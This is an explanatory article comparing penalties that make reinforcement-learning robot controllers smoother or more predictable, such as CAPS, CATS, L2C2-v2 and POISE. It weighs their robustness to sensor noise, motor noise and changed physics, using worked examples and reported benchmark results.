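# Trajectory-level penalties in reinforcement learning and their effect on robustness to perturbation

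## What a trajectory-level penalty is and what it should protect against

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. A policy can score well in the simulator where it learned and still move erratically, and a small change at test time (a noisy sensor, a weak motor, a heavier leg) can then make it fail. One family of remedies adds a penalty for erratic behaviour to the training objective. A one-step penalty compares only neighbouring time steps, for example by penalising every change in the action. A trajectory-level penalty depends on many time steps jointly, for example on how well a model could predict a whole sequence of actions. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, point out that researchers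 usually measure simplicity one action at a time, a timescale too short to show repetition.

### The decision problem and soft actor-critic

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and a reward function $r(s_t,a_t)$. For a simulated walking robot, the state $s_t$ might list joint angles and velocities, and the action $a_t$ the commands to the motors. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ assigns a probability to each action given the current state. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory, $\tau=(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots)$. Some methods insert an encoder, a network that compresses the state into a representation $z_t$, and the policy then chooses actions based on $z_t$.

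The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms maximise a discounted version,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, use a helpful reading of it: the episode ends at every step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average. Evaluation usually ignores the discount. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, an episode runs for 1,000 steps and the undiscounted return lies between 0 and 1,000.

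Most of the methods that penalise trajectories build on soft actor-critic (SAC). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe it as maximising reward and randomness together:

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's action distribution in state $s_t$, a measure of randomness defined below, and the temperature $\beta$ sets its weight. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. SAC trains two kinds of network, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the soft Q-value of an action, which is the reward expected to follow from it, including future entropy bonuses. The actor, which is the policy, shifts probability towards actions with high Q-values. Both learn from a replay buffer of past transitions, so SAC can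 reuse old experience. Haarnoja and colleagues also tune the temperature automatically so that average entropy matches a chosen target.

SAC is a convenient base because its critic adds up whatever per-step reward it receives, so any new goal that can be written as a per-step reward needs no new algorithm. The entropy bonus is less convenient because it rewards randomness, which a penalty on unpredictability discourages.

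### Three perturbations

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes three places where a disturbance can enter the loop between policy and environment, each of which gives a different test. At each step, the disturbance may alter the state before it reaches the policy, the action before it reaches the environment, or the environment itself.

Observation noise corrupts only the policy's input:

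$$\tilde s_t=s_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),$$

with $\epsilon_t$ usually drawn afresh at every step from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The robot's body still moves on from the true state $s_t$, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, stress in their version, where an adversary picks the disturbance. The size of $\sigma$ means little by itself. The same 0.1 may swamp a joint angle and vanish in a fast-changing velocity. For that reason Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark of robust learning algorithms, include a variant that scales the noise to the normal spread of each sensor reading.

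Action noise leaves the input alone and corrupts the command:

$$\tilde a_t=\mathrm{clip}(a_t+\epsilon_t,\,-1,\,1),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde a_t).$$

The clipping keeps commands within the range the simulator accepts. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a simulated human musculoskeletal system, both apply it. It also makes the disturbance milder for a policy that works at the extremes of the range than for one that works in the middle, because if a policy already commands the maximum value of 1, clipping removes every positive draw of the noise.

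Changed dynamics replace the transition rule $p$ with another rule $p'$ for the whole test. You and colleagues multiply the mass of the robot's body by factors from 0.25 to 1.75. Chen and colleagues scale gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.6 and 1.4 times their normal values. A classical answer to this threat, the robust MDP, trains for the worst case in a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible physics:

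$$\max_\pi\,\inf_{p'\in\mathcal{P}}\,J(\pi;p').$$

Trajectory-level penalties take a cheaper route. Training uses only the normal physics, and the designer hopes that regular behaviour will carry over.

Noise that changes at every step partly averages out, whereas a heavier body affects the motion in the same way throughout an episode. Success against one disturbance is therefore weak evidence of success against another. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust algorithms on a simulated hopping robot and found that the disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled best. For instance, an algorithm that trains against corrupted observations also outperformed the others on corrupted actions.

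### How a small error grows

A policy acts on the consequences of its own earlier actions, so an error at one step changes the input at the next. A one-dimensional balancing task shows the mechanism. Let $x_t$ be the robot's tilt, $u_t$ the correction, $\eta_t$ action noise and $\epsilon_t$ observation noise:

$$x_{t+1}=g\,x_t+u_t+\eta_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,(x_t+\epsilon_t).$$

The number $g$ describes the physics and $k$ how strongly the policy reacts. Substituting the policy into the physics gives

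$$x_{t+1}=(g-k)\,x_t-k\,\epsilon_t+\eta_t.$$

If $g=1.1$, an uncorrected tilt grows by 10% at each step. With no reaction ($k=0$), a tilt of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. The factor $g-k$ is 0.8 when $k=0.3$ and 0.1 when $k=1$, so earlier errors shrink at each step.

The two reacting policies have different weaknesses. Under observation noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt has a long-run spread of about $1.0\sigma$ for the strong reaction and only $0.5\sigma$ for the gentle one, because a policy that reacts less passes on less of the sensor's error. Under action noise, the gentle policy does worse, with a spread of $1.67\sigma$ compared with about $1.0\sigma$ for the strong one. If the physics changes to $g=1.35$, the gentle policy has a factor of 1.05 and falls over, while the strong one has a factor of 0.35 and remains stable.

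The most regular behaviour a trajectory-level penalty can favour is open-loop control, which follows a plan or prediction without using new observations. An open-loop policy is immune to observation noise, but it cannot correct a disturbed action or adapt to a heavier body. This suggests that penalties favouring regular behaviour should help most directly against observation noise. Any benefit under changed dynamics needs a further explanation, such as an inherently stable gait.

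The best-known theoretical bound on how fast errors can build up comes from imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each state, its return over $H$ steps falls short of the expert's by at most on the order of $\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this result to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one error per thousand decisions is enough to bring the bound to its maximum, $H$.

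Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for corrupted observations. Let $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ be the policy's behaviour when an adversary chooses the worst small error for every observation. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\;\le\;\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\big],$$

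where $R$ is the reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two action distributions give to the same event. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 20,000, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The inequality thus excludes a complete loss only if the average shift in action probabilities stays below half a percentage point. Real losses may be far smaller than such a ceiling.

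With continuous actions, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems in which disturbances fade quickly on their own. They prove that when any smooth, deterministic imitator operates in these systems, its errors exceed those it makes on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The imitator's own reactions destabilise a system that would have settled without them. In their simulations, doing nothing caused larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than every learned policy, and imitators that executed blocks of four or eight actions without observing the system in between accumulated less error than those that reacted at every step. These theorems cover learning without access to the environment. A reinforcement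 learner trains on its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them, though not necessarily from disturbances absent from training.

### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

A penalty on irregular behaviour needs a number for irregularity, and most of the candidates come from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

the average number of bits needed to record its value. A fair coin has 1 bit, a certain outcome 0. The joint entropy $H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ applies the same formula to a whole sequence.

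The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big].$$

It is the number of extra bits that one pays for recording outcomes of $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is never negative, and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the product of their separate distributions. It measures how much one of them reveals about the other. Total correlation extends this to any number of quantities:

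$$C(X_1;\dots;X_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\prod_i p(x_i)}\Big]=\sum_i H(X_i)-H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

You et al., who use total correlation as a training objective, interpret it as the reduction in code length from encoding a sequence as a whole instead of item by item. Papers in this field often use natural logarithms and measure information in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Sequences of four binary actions are enough to show how much these measures differ. The last column shows how often the action changes, on average, over the three transitions, which is what a simple one-step penalty penalizes.

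| Behaviour | Possible sequences | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Expected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0000 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Strict alternation, random start | 0101 or 1010 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 3 |
| Independent coin flips | all 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 |

When four actions strictly alternate, each one on its own is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, so their individual entropies add up to 4 bits. The first action determines the other three, so the joint entropy is only 1 bit and the total correlation is $4-1=3$ bits. A one-step penalty ranks this behaviour worst, below pure chance, even though it is fully predictable after the first action and legged robots depend on this kind of back-and-forth movement.

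The constant sequence has the lowest possible joint entropy, so a strong entropy penalty can reward a robot for standing still unless the task reward outweighs it. Its total correlation is 0, the same as for coin flips, because a sequence that never varies has nothing to correlate. Fixing the starting action of the alternating sequence also reduces both its entropy and its total correlation to 0. Maximising total correlation therefore favours behaviour that is both varied and internally consistent, rather than merely predictable, which is all that minimising entropy favours.

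The entropy of a sequence also differs from the entropy in SAC's objective, which measures how random the policy's action is once the state is known. The behaviour of a deterministic policy can still be unpredictable. For example, if a policy copies a new random bit from a sensor at each step, the state determines its action, so SAC's entropy is 0. Over four steps, however, its action sequence has 4 bits of entropy, the same as four fair coin flips.

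### From a sequence to a bonus at each step

SAC cannot use joint entropy or total correlation directly. Both depend on the probability of entire trajectories, which nobody can write down for a robot, and neither is a per-step reward. A variational bound addresses both problems by replacing the unknown distribution with a learned model.

For the entropy of an action sequence, the chain rule of probability first splits the total into steps:

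$$H(a_1,\dots,a_T)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1})\Big].$$

The true conditional probabilities $p$ are unknown, so a network $q$ learns to predict each action from the earlier ones. Swapping $q$ for $p$ can only raise the value:

$$H(a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\le\;-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log q(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1})\Big].$$

The gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, which shrinks as the predictor improves. The right-hand side is a sum over time steps, so lowering it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward,

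$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\log q(a_t\mid a_{1:t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a perfect predictor, strict alternation pays 1 bit at the first step and nothing afterwards, and coin flips pay 1 bit every time. An untrained predictor that gives both actions probability one half charges all behaviours alike, so the bonus begins to distinguish between them only as $q$ learns. It also keeps shifting during training, because the policy and the predictor adapt to each other.

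The critic adds up the bonuses from future steps along with future rewards, so the policy can take a worse action now to reach a situation in which its later actions are easy to predict. A one-step penalty enters the return in the same way. The trajectory-level penalty differs because $q$ uses the history. Without it, the penalty would be the same for alternating between two actions as for choosing between them by coin flip.

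Saanum and colleagues write the general scheme as reward minus $\alpha$ times a complexity cost. The scheme reduces to SAC when the cost is $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ and gives a sequence penalty when the cost depends on past actions.

Mutual information allows a similar replacement. Eysenbach and colleagues start from the inequality

$$I(X;Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{m(y)}\Big],$$

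which holds for any distribution $m$. How tight it is depends on the choice of $m$. Suppose that $X$ is the sequence of states, $Y$ is the alternating action sequence, and the states fully determine the actions. The true mutual information is then 1 bit. If $m$ treats every action as a separate coin flip, the bound comes to 4 bits. If $m$ predicts each action from the one before, the bound is exactly 1 bit. The 3 bits of difference are the total correlation of the sequence, the part that a memoryless model cannot exploit.

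Training that reduces a quantity needs an upper bound, because the quantity can't exceed it, and training that increases a quantity needs a lower bound. The goal for total correlation is to increase it, and an appendix to *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* derives a lower bound by the same substitution. The appendix also splits total correlation itself into contributions from single steps, each equal to what the history adds to the prediction of the next item. In the alternating sequence, these contributions are 0, 1, 1 and 1 bits. For endless episodes, the appendix weights them by $\gamma^t$, as with rewards.

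### Retention

To compare policies under perturbation one needs to separate robustness from general skill. Retention does this with a ratio:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{return under perturbation}}{\text{return of the same policy without it}}.$$

Chen and colleagues tested a robot controller that must insert a battery into a computer mouse using camera images. At the strongest settings they tested, the controller kept 95% of its performance under altered gravity and 33% under image blur.

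Methods can rank differently by their return under noise than by retention, the share of their noise-free return that they keep. Saanum and colleagues tested four methods with observation noise. SAC fell to 30% of its noise-free return, and their own LZ-SAC, which rewards compressible action sequences, fell to 28%. The other two methods lost a smaller share. LZ-SAC still had the highest return at every noise level because its return without noise was higher to begin with.

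The retention ratio also requires a scale on which zero means no success. The DeepMind Control Suite has such a scale, but many other tasks do not. In a pushing task that Chen and colleagues use, a trained policy scores about −24 and a random one about −146, so a fall from trained to random behaviour would give a retention of about 6. Their main comparison avoids this problem by rescaling every score using two fixed reference returns for the task. Even on a suitable scale, a policy can have a high ratio when it earns little reward even without perturbation. A robot that holds its motors still regardless of its sensors has a retention of 1 under any amount of observation noise, as long as it earns some reward.

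## Penalising the change in action from one step to the next

A one-step penalty needs no model of sequences, so it is a simpler baseline that trajectory-level methods need to outperform. It was first used to protect machinery. Policies trained in simulation often produce rapidly oscillating motor commands, which waste power, overheat the motors and wear out parts on a real robot.

### The two penalties of CAPS

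Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that most later work modifies, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). If $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy takes in state $s$, CAPS maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|-\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|,\qquad \bar s_t\sim\mathcal N(s_t,\sigma).$$

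The first penalty promotes temporal smoothness, meaning that the action changes little along the path the robot takes. The second promotes spatial smoothness, meaning that the action changes little when the state shifts slightly in any direction. To compute the second penalty, the method samples a nearby state $\bar s_t$ from a normal distribution whose width $\sigma$ reflects the expected sensor noise. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the two penalties.

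Both penalties are terms in the actor's objective rather than the reward, so the critic's estimates do not include them. The policy therefore cannot learn to accept one abrupt action now in exchange for steadier actions later, as it could with a per-step bonus in the reward.

To measure the effect, Mysore and colleagues break the sequence of actions down into frequencies with a Fourier transform and compute a smoothness score:

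$$\mathrm{Sm}=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i f_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is the amplitude of the component with frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of components and $f_s$ is the number of actions per second. Lower scores mean smoother control. Papers scale the amplitudes differently, so scores are comparable only within one paper and one task. The score is also a poor measure of predictability. A gait that repeats five times per second scores two and a half times as high as the same gait repeating twice per second, although an observer could predict both equally well. Halving every action also halves the score, because the score is proportional to amplitude.

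Mysore and colleagues showed the need for such a penalty with a trivial task in which the policy observes its distance from a target and the best action equals that distance. An unpenalised policy learned something close to on-off control and oscillated around the target, while CAPS produced a nearly proportional response. On four standard simulated tasks with four learning algorithms, CAPS lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) in all 16 combinations, but sometimes reduced the return. With SAC on a pendulum task, for example, the return fell from −140 to −166.

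They then flew a real quadrotor drone with policies trained in simulation. Compared with an earlier learned controller whose reward included smoothness, CAPS cut the average current from 22.9 to 4.9 amperes but tracked the pilot's commands less accurately, with an error of 9.3 instead of 5.2 degrees per second. Training with only the temporal penalty gave a lower tracking error than CAPS (7.8), but the drone drew 7.6 amperes and its smoothness score was seven times as high (lower is smoother). Training with only the spatial penalty gave the highest tracking error (14.9). Mysore and colleagues concluded that a policy needs both penalties to transfer from simulation to reality.

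### Four variations

CAPS places its imaginary states at the same distance wherever the robot is. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) instead scales the neighbourhood to the step the robot has just taken, so the policy must act similarly across the states that one step spans but may act quite differently beyond them. Kobayashi also pointed out that the temporal penalty in CAPS constrains actions across the whole trajectory. If each action must resemble the next, the first must also resemble the last, and a strong penalty pushes the policy towards one nearly constant action. A one-step penalty therefore shapes long stretches of behaviour, but the only regular pattern it favours is a constant action.

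Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial penalty, because in the CAPS experiments the temporal one had mattered more for smooth actions. Their method, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the rate of change:

$$\left\|\frac{\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1}}{\tanh(\Delta_t+\Delta_{t-1})+\epsilon}\right\|^2,$$

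where $\Delta_t=a_{t+1}-a_t$ is the change in action at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A steady increase in the action now costs nothing. Strict alternation between two actions remains expensive, however. In that case each change reverses the one before, so $\Delta_t+\Delta_{t-1}=0$, the denominator shrinks to $\epsilon$, and the penalty becomes enormous.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) combines this term with a new spatial penalty in a method called ASAP. ASAP treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. A second output of the policy network predicts the next action from the previous state, and the spatial penalty pulls the actual action towards that prediction. On six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with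 proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, and 27.9% with SAC.

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the policy network as well as its training. It attributes fluctuating actions to observation noise and to a policy that reacts too sharply, and adds a layer to address each. The first layer filters observations by frequency, and the second limits how strongly the output responds to the input.

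### CATS: whether the temporal penalty is enough

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that a temporal penalty does not help with sensor noise. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Its method, CATS, keeps only the temporal penalty from CAPS, in squared form, and gradually raises its weight during training.

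Their argument starts from the two sources of a change in action. Let $\mu(\tilde s_t)$ be the policy's average action for the noisy observation $\tilde s_t=s_t+\epsilon_t$, and let the matrix $M$ (the Jacobian of $\mu$) describe how strongly each part of the action responds to each part of the observation. Then

$$\Big\|\frac{da_t}{dt}\Big\|=\Big\|M\frac{ds_t}{dt}+M\frac{d\epsilon_t}{dt}\Big\|\;\le\;\Big\|M\frac{ds_t}{dt}\Big\|+\|M\|\,\Big\|\frac{d\epsilon_t}{dt}\Big\|.$$

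The first term depends on the policy's response in the direction the state is moving, which is the response that a temporal penalty reduces. The second depends on the policy's response in the direction of the noise. That direction is unknown in advance, so the bound uses $\|M\|$, the strongest response in any direction.

A policy can have zero temporal penalty and still be sensitive to sensor error. Suppose a state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, the robot only ever moves along $x$, and the policy is $a=10y$. The action never changes along the robot's path, so the temporal penalty is zero, but an error of 0.1 in the sensor for $y$ shifts the action by 1.

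Ahn and colleagues show that the temporal penalty nevertheless has a spatial effect. They compare two quantities:

$$L_T=\mathbb E_{s,s'}\|\mu(s)-\mu(s')\|^2,\qquad L_S=\mathbb E_{s'}\,\mathbb E_{u,v\mid s'}\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2.$$

$L_T$ is the temporal penalty, averaged over transitions from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$. $L_S$ compares the actions at two states $u$ and $v$, drawn independently from the states that lead to a fixed next state $s'$.

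The proof groups the transitions by their next state. Within one group, let $\bar\mu(s')$ be the average action over the preceding states. The mean squared distance from any fixed point equals the spread around the average plus the squared distance from the average to that point, so

$$\mathbb E_u\|\mu(u)-\mu(s')\|^2=\mathbb E_u\|\mu(u)-\bar\mu(s')\|^2+\|\bar\mu(s')-\mu(s')\|^2.$$

The spread around the average is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws. Averaging over all next states therefore gives

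$$L_T=\tfrac12 L_S+\mathbb E_{s'}\|\bar\mu(s')-\mu(s')\|^2,$$

and because the last term cannot be negative, $L_S\le 2L_T$. If two equally likely states with actions 0.4 and 0.6 both lead to a state with action 0.5, then $L_T=0.01$ and $L_S=0.02$, and the bound holds with equality. In effect, the penalty pulls both actions towards the same third action and so towards each other.

This does not yet make the policy insensitive to noise. The inequality concerns states that share a next state, whereas sensor noise replaces a state with a nearby one, which may not lead to any of the same next states. If every next state had only one possible predecessor, $L_S$ would be zero for any policy, even one whose actions changed sharply between nearby states. In the example with $a=10y$, states with different values of $y$ never lead to the same next state, so the penalty does not limit how much their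 actions differ. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hypothesise that, in most physical tasks, nearby states can lead to many of the same next states.

To test the hypothesis, they first estimated $L_S$ from 10,000 episodes per policy by pairing transitions that ended in nearly the same place. With PPO, CATS lowered the estimate from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 0.535 to 0.038 on the two-legged Walker. The estimate is not scaled to the overall range of each policy's actions, so part of this drop may reflect actions that vary less everywhere. They then ran a more direct test, adding noise to observations and measuring how much the action changed. CATS was about as insensitive to the noise as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except with SAC on a lunar-landing task.

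The other ingredient of CATS is the linear ramp-up. After $k$ of $K$ training steps, the actor minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\frac{k}{K}\,\lambda L_T,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual loss of PPO or SAC. The policy first finds out how to earn reward and then smooths what it has learned. The method adds one setting to tune and 19.8% to the training time, the least of the six methods that Ahn and colleagues timed.

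### Return and retention under observation noise

The main experiment tested PPO and SAC on five simulated tasks (Hopper, Walker, the four-legged Ant, a pendulum and the lunar lander), with ten training runs for each combination. Without noise, CATS lowered the smoothness score by an average of 63.2%, with reductions ranging from 7% for PPO on the lunar lander to 91% for PPO on Ant. It was the only method that never reduced the mean return on Ant, Hopper or Walker. The comparison favours CATS somewhat, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but ran the other methods with settings collected by the ASAP team.

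The noise test added uniform noise to each sensor reading used by the trained Hopper and Walker policies. A noise level of 0.5 means errors of up to half the reading's usual standard deviation. At this level on Hopper, the mean return of SAC with CATS fell from 3,046 to 1,846, while that of plain SAC fell from 2,656 to 1,114. The 95% confidence intervals of the two noisy returns do not overlap. The table gives the mean returns without noise and at noise level 0.5, with the retention calculated from them in brackets.

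| Task and algorithm | No penalty | CAPS | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 → 1,343 (51%) | 2,440 → 1,500 (61%) | 1,878 → 1,228 (65%) | 3,002 → 1,743 (58%) |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 → 1,114 (42%) | 2,856 → 1,063 (37%) | 2,570 → 1,384 (54%) | 3,046 → 1,846 (61%) |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 → 1,652 (47%) | 3,626 → 2,398 (66%) | 2,344 → 2,109 (90%) | 4,071 → 2,427 (60%) |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 → 2,902 (69%) | 4,651 → 3,082 (66%) | 4,419 → 3,692 (84%) | 4,714 → 3,583 (76%) |

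CATS has higher return and retention than the unpenalised policy in every row. Its advantage over the other methods is mostly a higher return without noise. LipsNet++ keeps a larger share of its return than CATS in three of the four rows, and on Walker with SAC it also has the higher return under noise. On Walker with PPO, CAPS had a higher return than CATS at a noise level of 0.2 (3,831 against 3,588). The intervals on Walker are also wide, and with SAC at the highest noise level, those of CATS and the unpenalised policy overlap heavily.

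The noise also undoes much of the smoothing. On Hopper with SAC, the smoothness score of CATS rises from 0.259 to 1.429 at the highest noise level, close to plain SAC's 1.507 without noise.

### Matched smoothness and the ramp-up

A method can keep more return simply by smoothing less, so Ahn and colleagues also compared methods at equal smoothness. They trained CAPS with only its temporal penalty, CAPS with only its spatial penalty, and LipsNet++, each at several strengths, and grouped the policies whose smoothness scores came within 10% of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. At moderate smoothness the returns were similar. With stronger smoothing, the temporal penalty preserved substantially more return on both Hopper and Walker. This fits the idea that a spatial penalty also suppresses reactions the robot needs. However, the comparison used noise-free observations, so it measures the return lost to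 a spatial penalty but not any benefit the penalty may have under noise.

The ramp-up ablation compared CATS with two constant penalties on Ant, Hopper and Walker. One used half the final weight $\lambda$ throughout, which matches the average weight of CATS, and the other used the full weight from the start. CATS had the highest return in five of the six combinations of algorithm and environment. The difference was largest for SAC on Ant, where the return was 4,251 with CATS, 3,129 with the half-weight penalty and 2,572 with the full-weight penalty. Plain SAC had a return of 3,656, so in this case both constant penalties lowered the return, while CATS raised it.

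The ramp-up also seemed to reduce sensitivity to noise. On Hopper with PPO, at a noise level of 0.3, sensitivity was about a fifth lower than with the half-weight penalty. But CATS ends training with twice the weight of that control, and the sensitivity comparison did not include the full-weight control, so the reduction may be due to the heavier penalty rather than the schedule.

### A robot arm

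Ahn and colleagues also trained PPO policies in simulation to control a Franka robot arm from camera images and joint readings. In one task, the arm had to reach a target and stay there for one second, and in the other it had to place a cube on a table. They did not randomise the simulator's physics during training. They then ran each method's best policy from simulation on the real arm.

In simulation, all three methods reached within 10 cm of every target. On the real arm, plain PPO did so for 3 of 36 targets, CAPS for 18 and CATS for 26. Within 5 cm, the counts were 1, 0 and 6. The smoothness score of CATS was almost the same in simulation (0.106) and reality (0.105), whereas the score of the temporal-only policies in Mysore and colleagues' drone experiment rose about twentyfold. The methods differed less at placing the cube, where PPO succeeded in 4 of ten attempts, CAPS in 6 and CATS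 in 5. Each method had one policy tested on the real arm, so the ranking of CAPS and CATS could depend on which policy happened to perform best in simulation.

Ahn and colleagues did not test action noise or changed dynamics separately, and their noise test covered only two of the five tasks. On the real arm, the camera, the motors and the physics all differed from the simulator, so it is unclear which difference the smoother policies handled better. The missing tests matter because a one-step penalty favours gentle reactions, which in the earlier balancing example helped only against observation noise.

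### Contrary findings

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, returned to L2C2 and found that the original version hardly smooths at all. They give three reasons:

- L2C2 weights each imaginary state by its closeness, measured by the coordinate that moved furthest. With many coordinates, at least one has almost always moved nearly as far as allowed, so nearly every state gets close to the minimum weight.
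- The measure of difference between two action distributions has an upper limit. Where the policy changes most abruptly, the measure levels off and training receives almost no signal to correct it.
- Averaging over all the data spends effort on states where the policy is already smooth and too little on the worst ones.

Their new version, L2C2-v2, changes the distance measure, replaces the bounded measure with a form of KL divergence, and prioritises the worst cases. They tested it on three simulated tasks with two algorithms and 20 training runs each, under Gaussian observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. It produced smoother actions in all six combinations of task and algorithm and a higher return in five. They report returns only under noise, so readers can't calculate retention from these results.

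On Ant, however, stronger smoothing with L2C2-v2 steadily lowered the return. Kobayashi and Yamanaka explain that the task rewards speed, which smoothing reduces. CATS, by contrast, raised the mean return on Ant, but the constant penalties in its ablation lowered it with SAC. The results of both papers therefore indicate that a strong penalty from the start can lower the return on this task.

The papers disagree more about how early smoothing affects learning. Ahn and colleagues want the policy to explore freely first. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a four-legged robot with L2C2-v2 from the start, though at a tenth of the weights used in their simulated tasks. Midway through training, the robot followed speed commands less accurately than one trained without a penalty, but by the end it had caught up and used less energy. A robot trained with a simpler, weaker penalty did well at first and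 then deteriorated, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka take as a sign that too weak a penalty can destabilise learning. When they doubled the sideways speed commands and removed the pauses between commands, the robot trained without a penalty fell, while the one trained with L2C2-v2 kept walking.

A more basic objection to penalising the actor is that the problem starts in the critic. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, argue that the actor follows the critic, so if the action with the highest estimated value jumps from one state to the next, training pushes the actor to jump too. *POISE* (2026) builds on this idea by penalising the critic according to how much estimated value the policy would lose by repeating the previous best action for one more step. With TD3, which is similar to SAC but has a deterministic policy,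 POISE lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by a factor of 5.9 on average over six tasks. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP all stayed below a factor of two in the same experiment, and on some tasks CAPS and ASAP made the actions less smooth than no penalty did.

The same experiment shows that smoother actions do not guarantee robustness. Under mild observation noise, up to a tenth of each reading's standard deviation, plain TD3 kept about 98% of its return on Hopper, POISE kept about 97%, and CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP kept 87% to 93%. A harsher test forced the robot to hold each action for four steps, so it reacted a quarter as often. Plain TD3 and the three actor penalties lost 89% to 100% of their return on Hopper and Walker, while POISE lost 42% on Hopper and 34% on Walker. The test did not include CATS or any trajectory-level method.

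## Robust Predictable Control, which charges for information the agent did not predict

Robust Predictable Control (RPC), which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalises the agent for information it did not predict. An RPC policy can alternate between two actions indefinitely with almost no penalty, as long as the agent can tell in advance which one comes next. A penalty on changes in action would apply to every switch, even one that an observer could have predicted several steps ahead.

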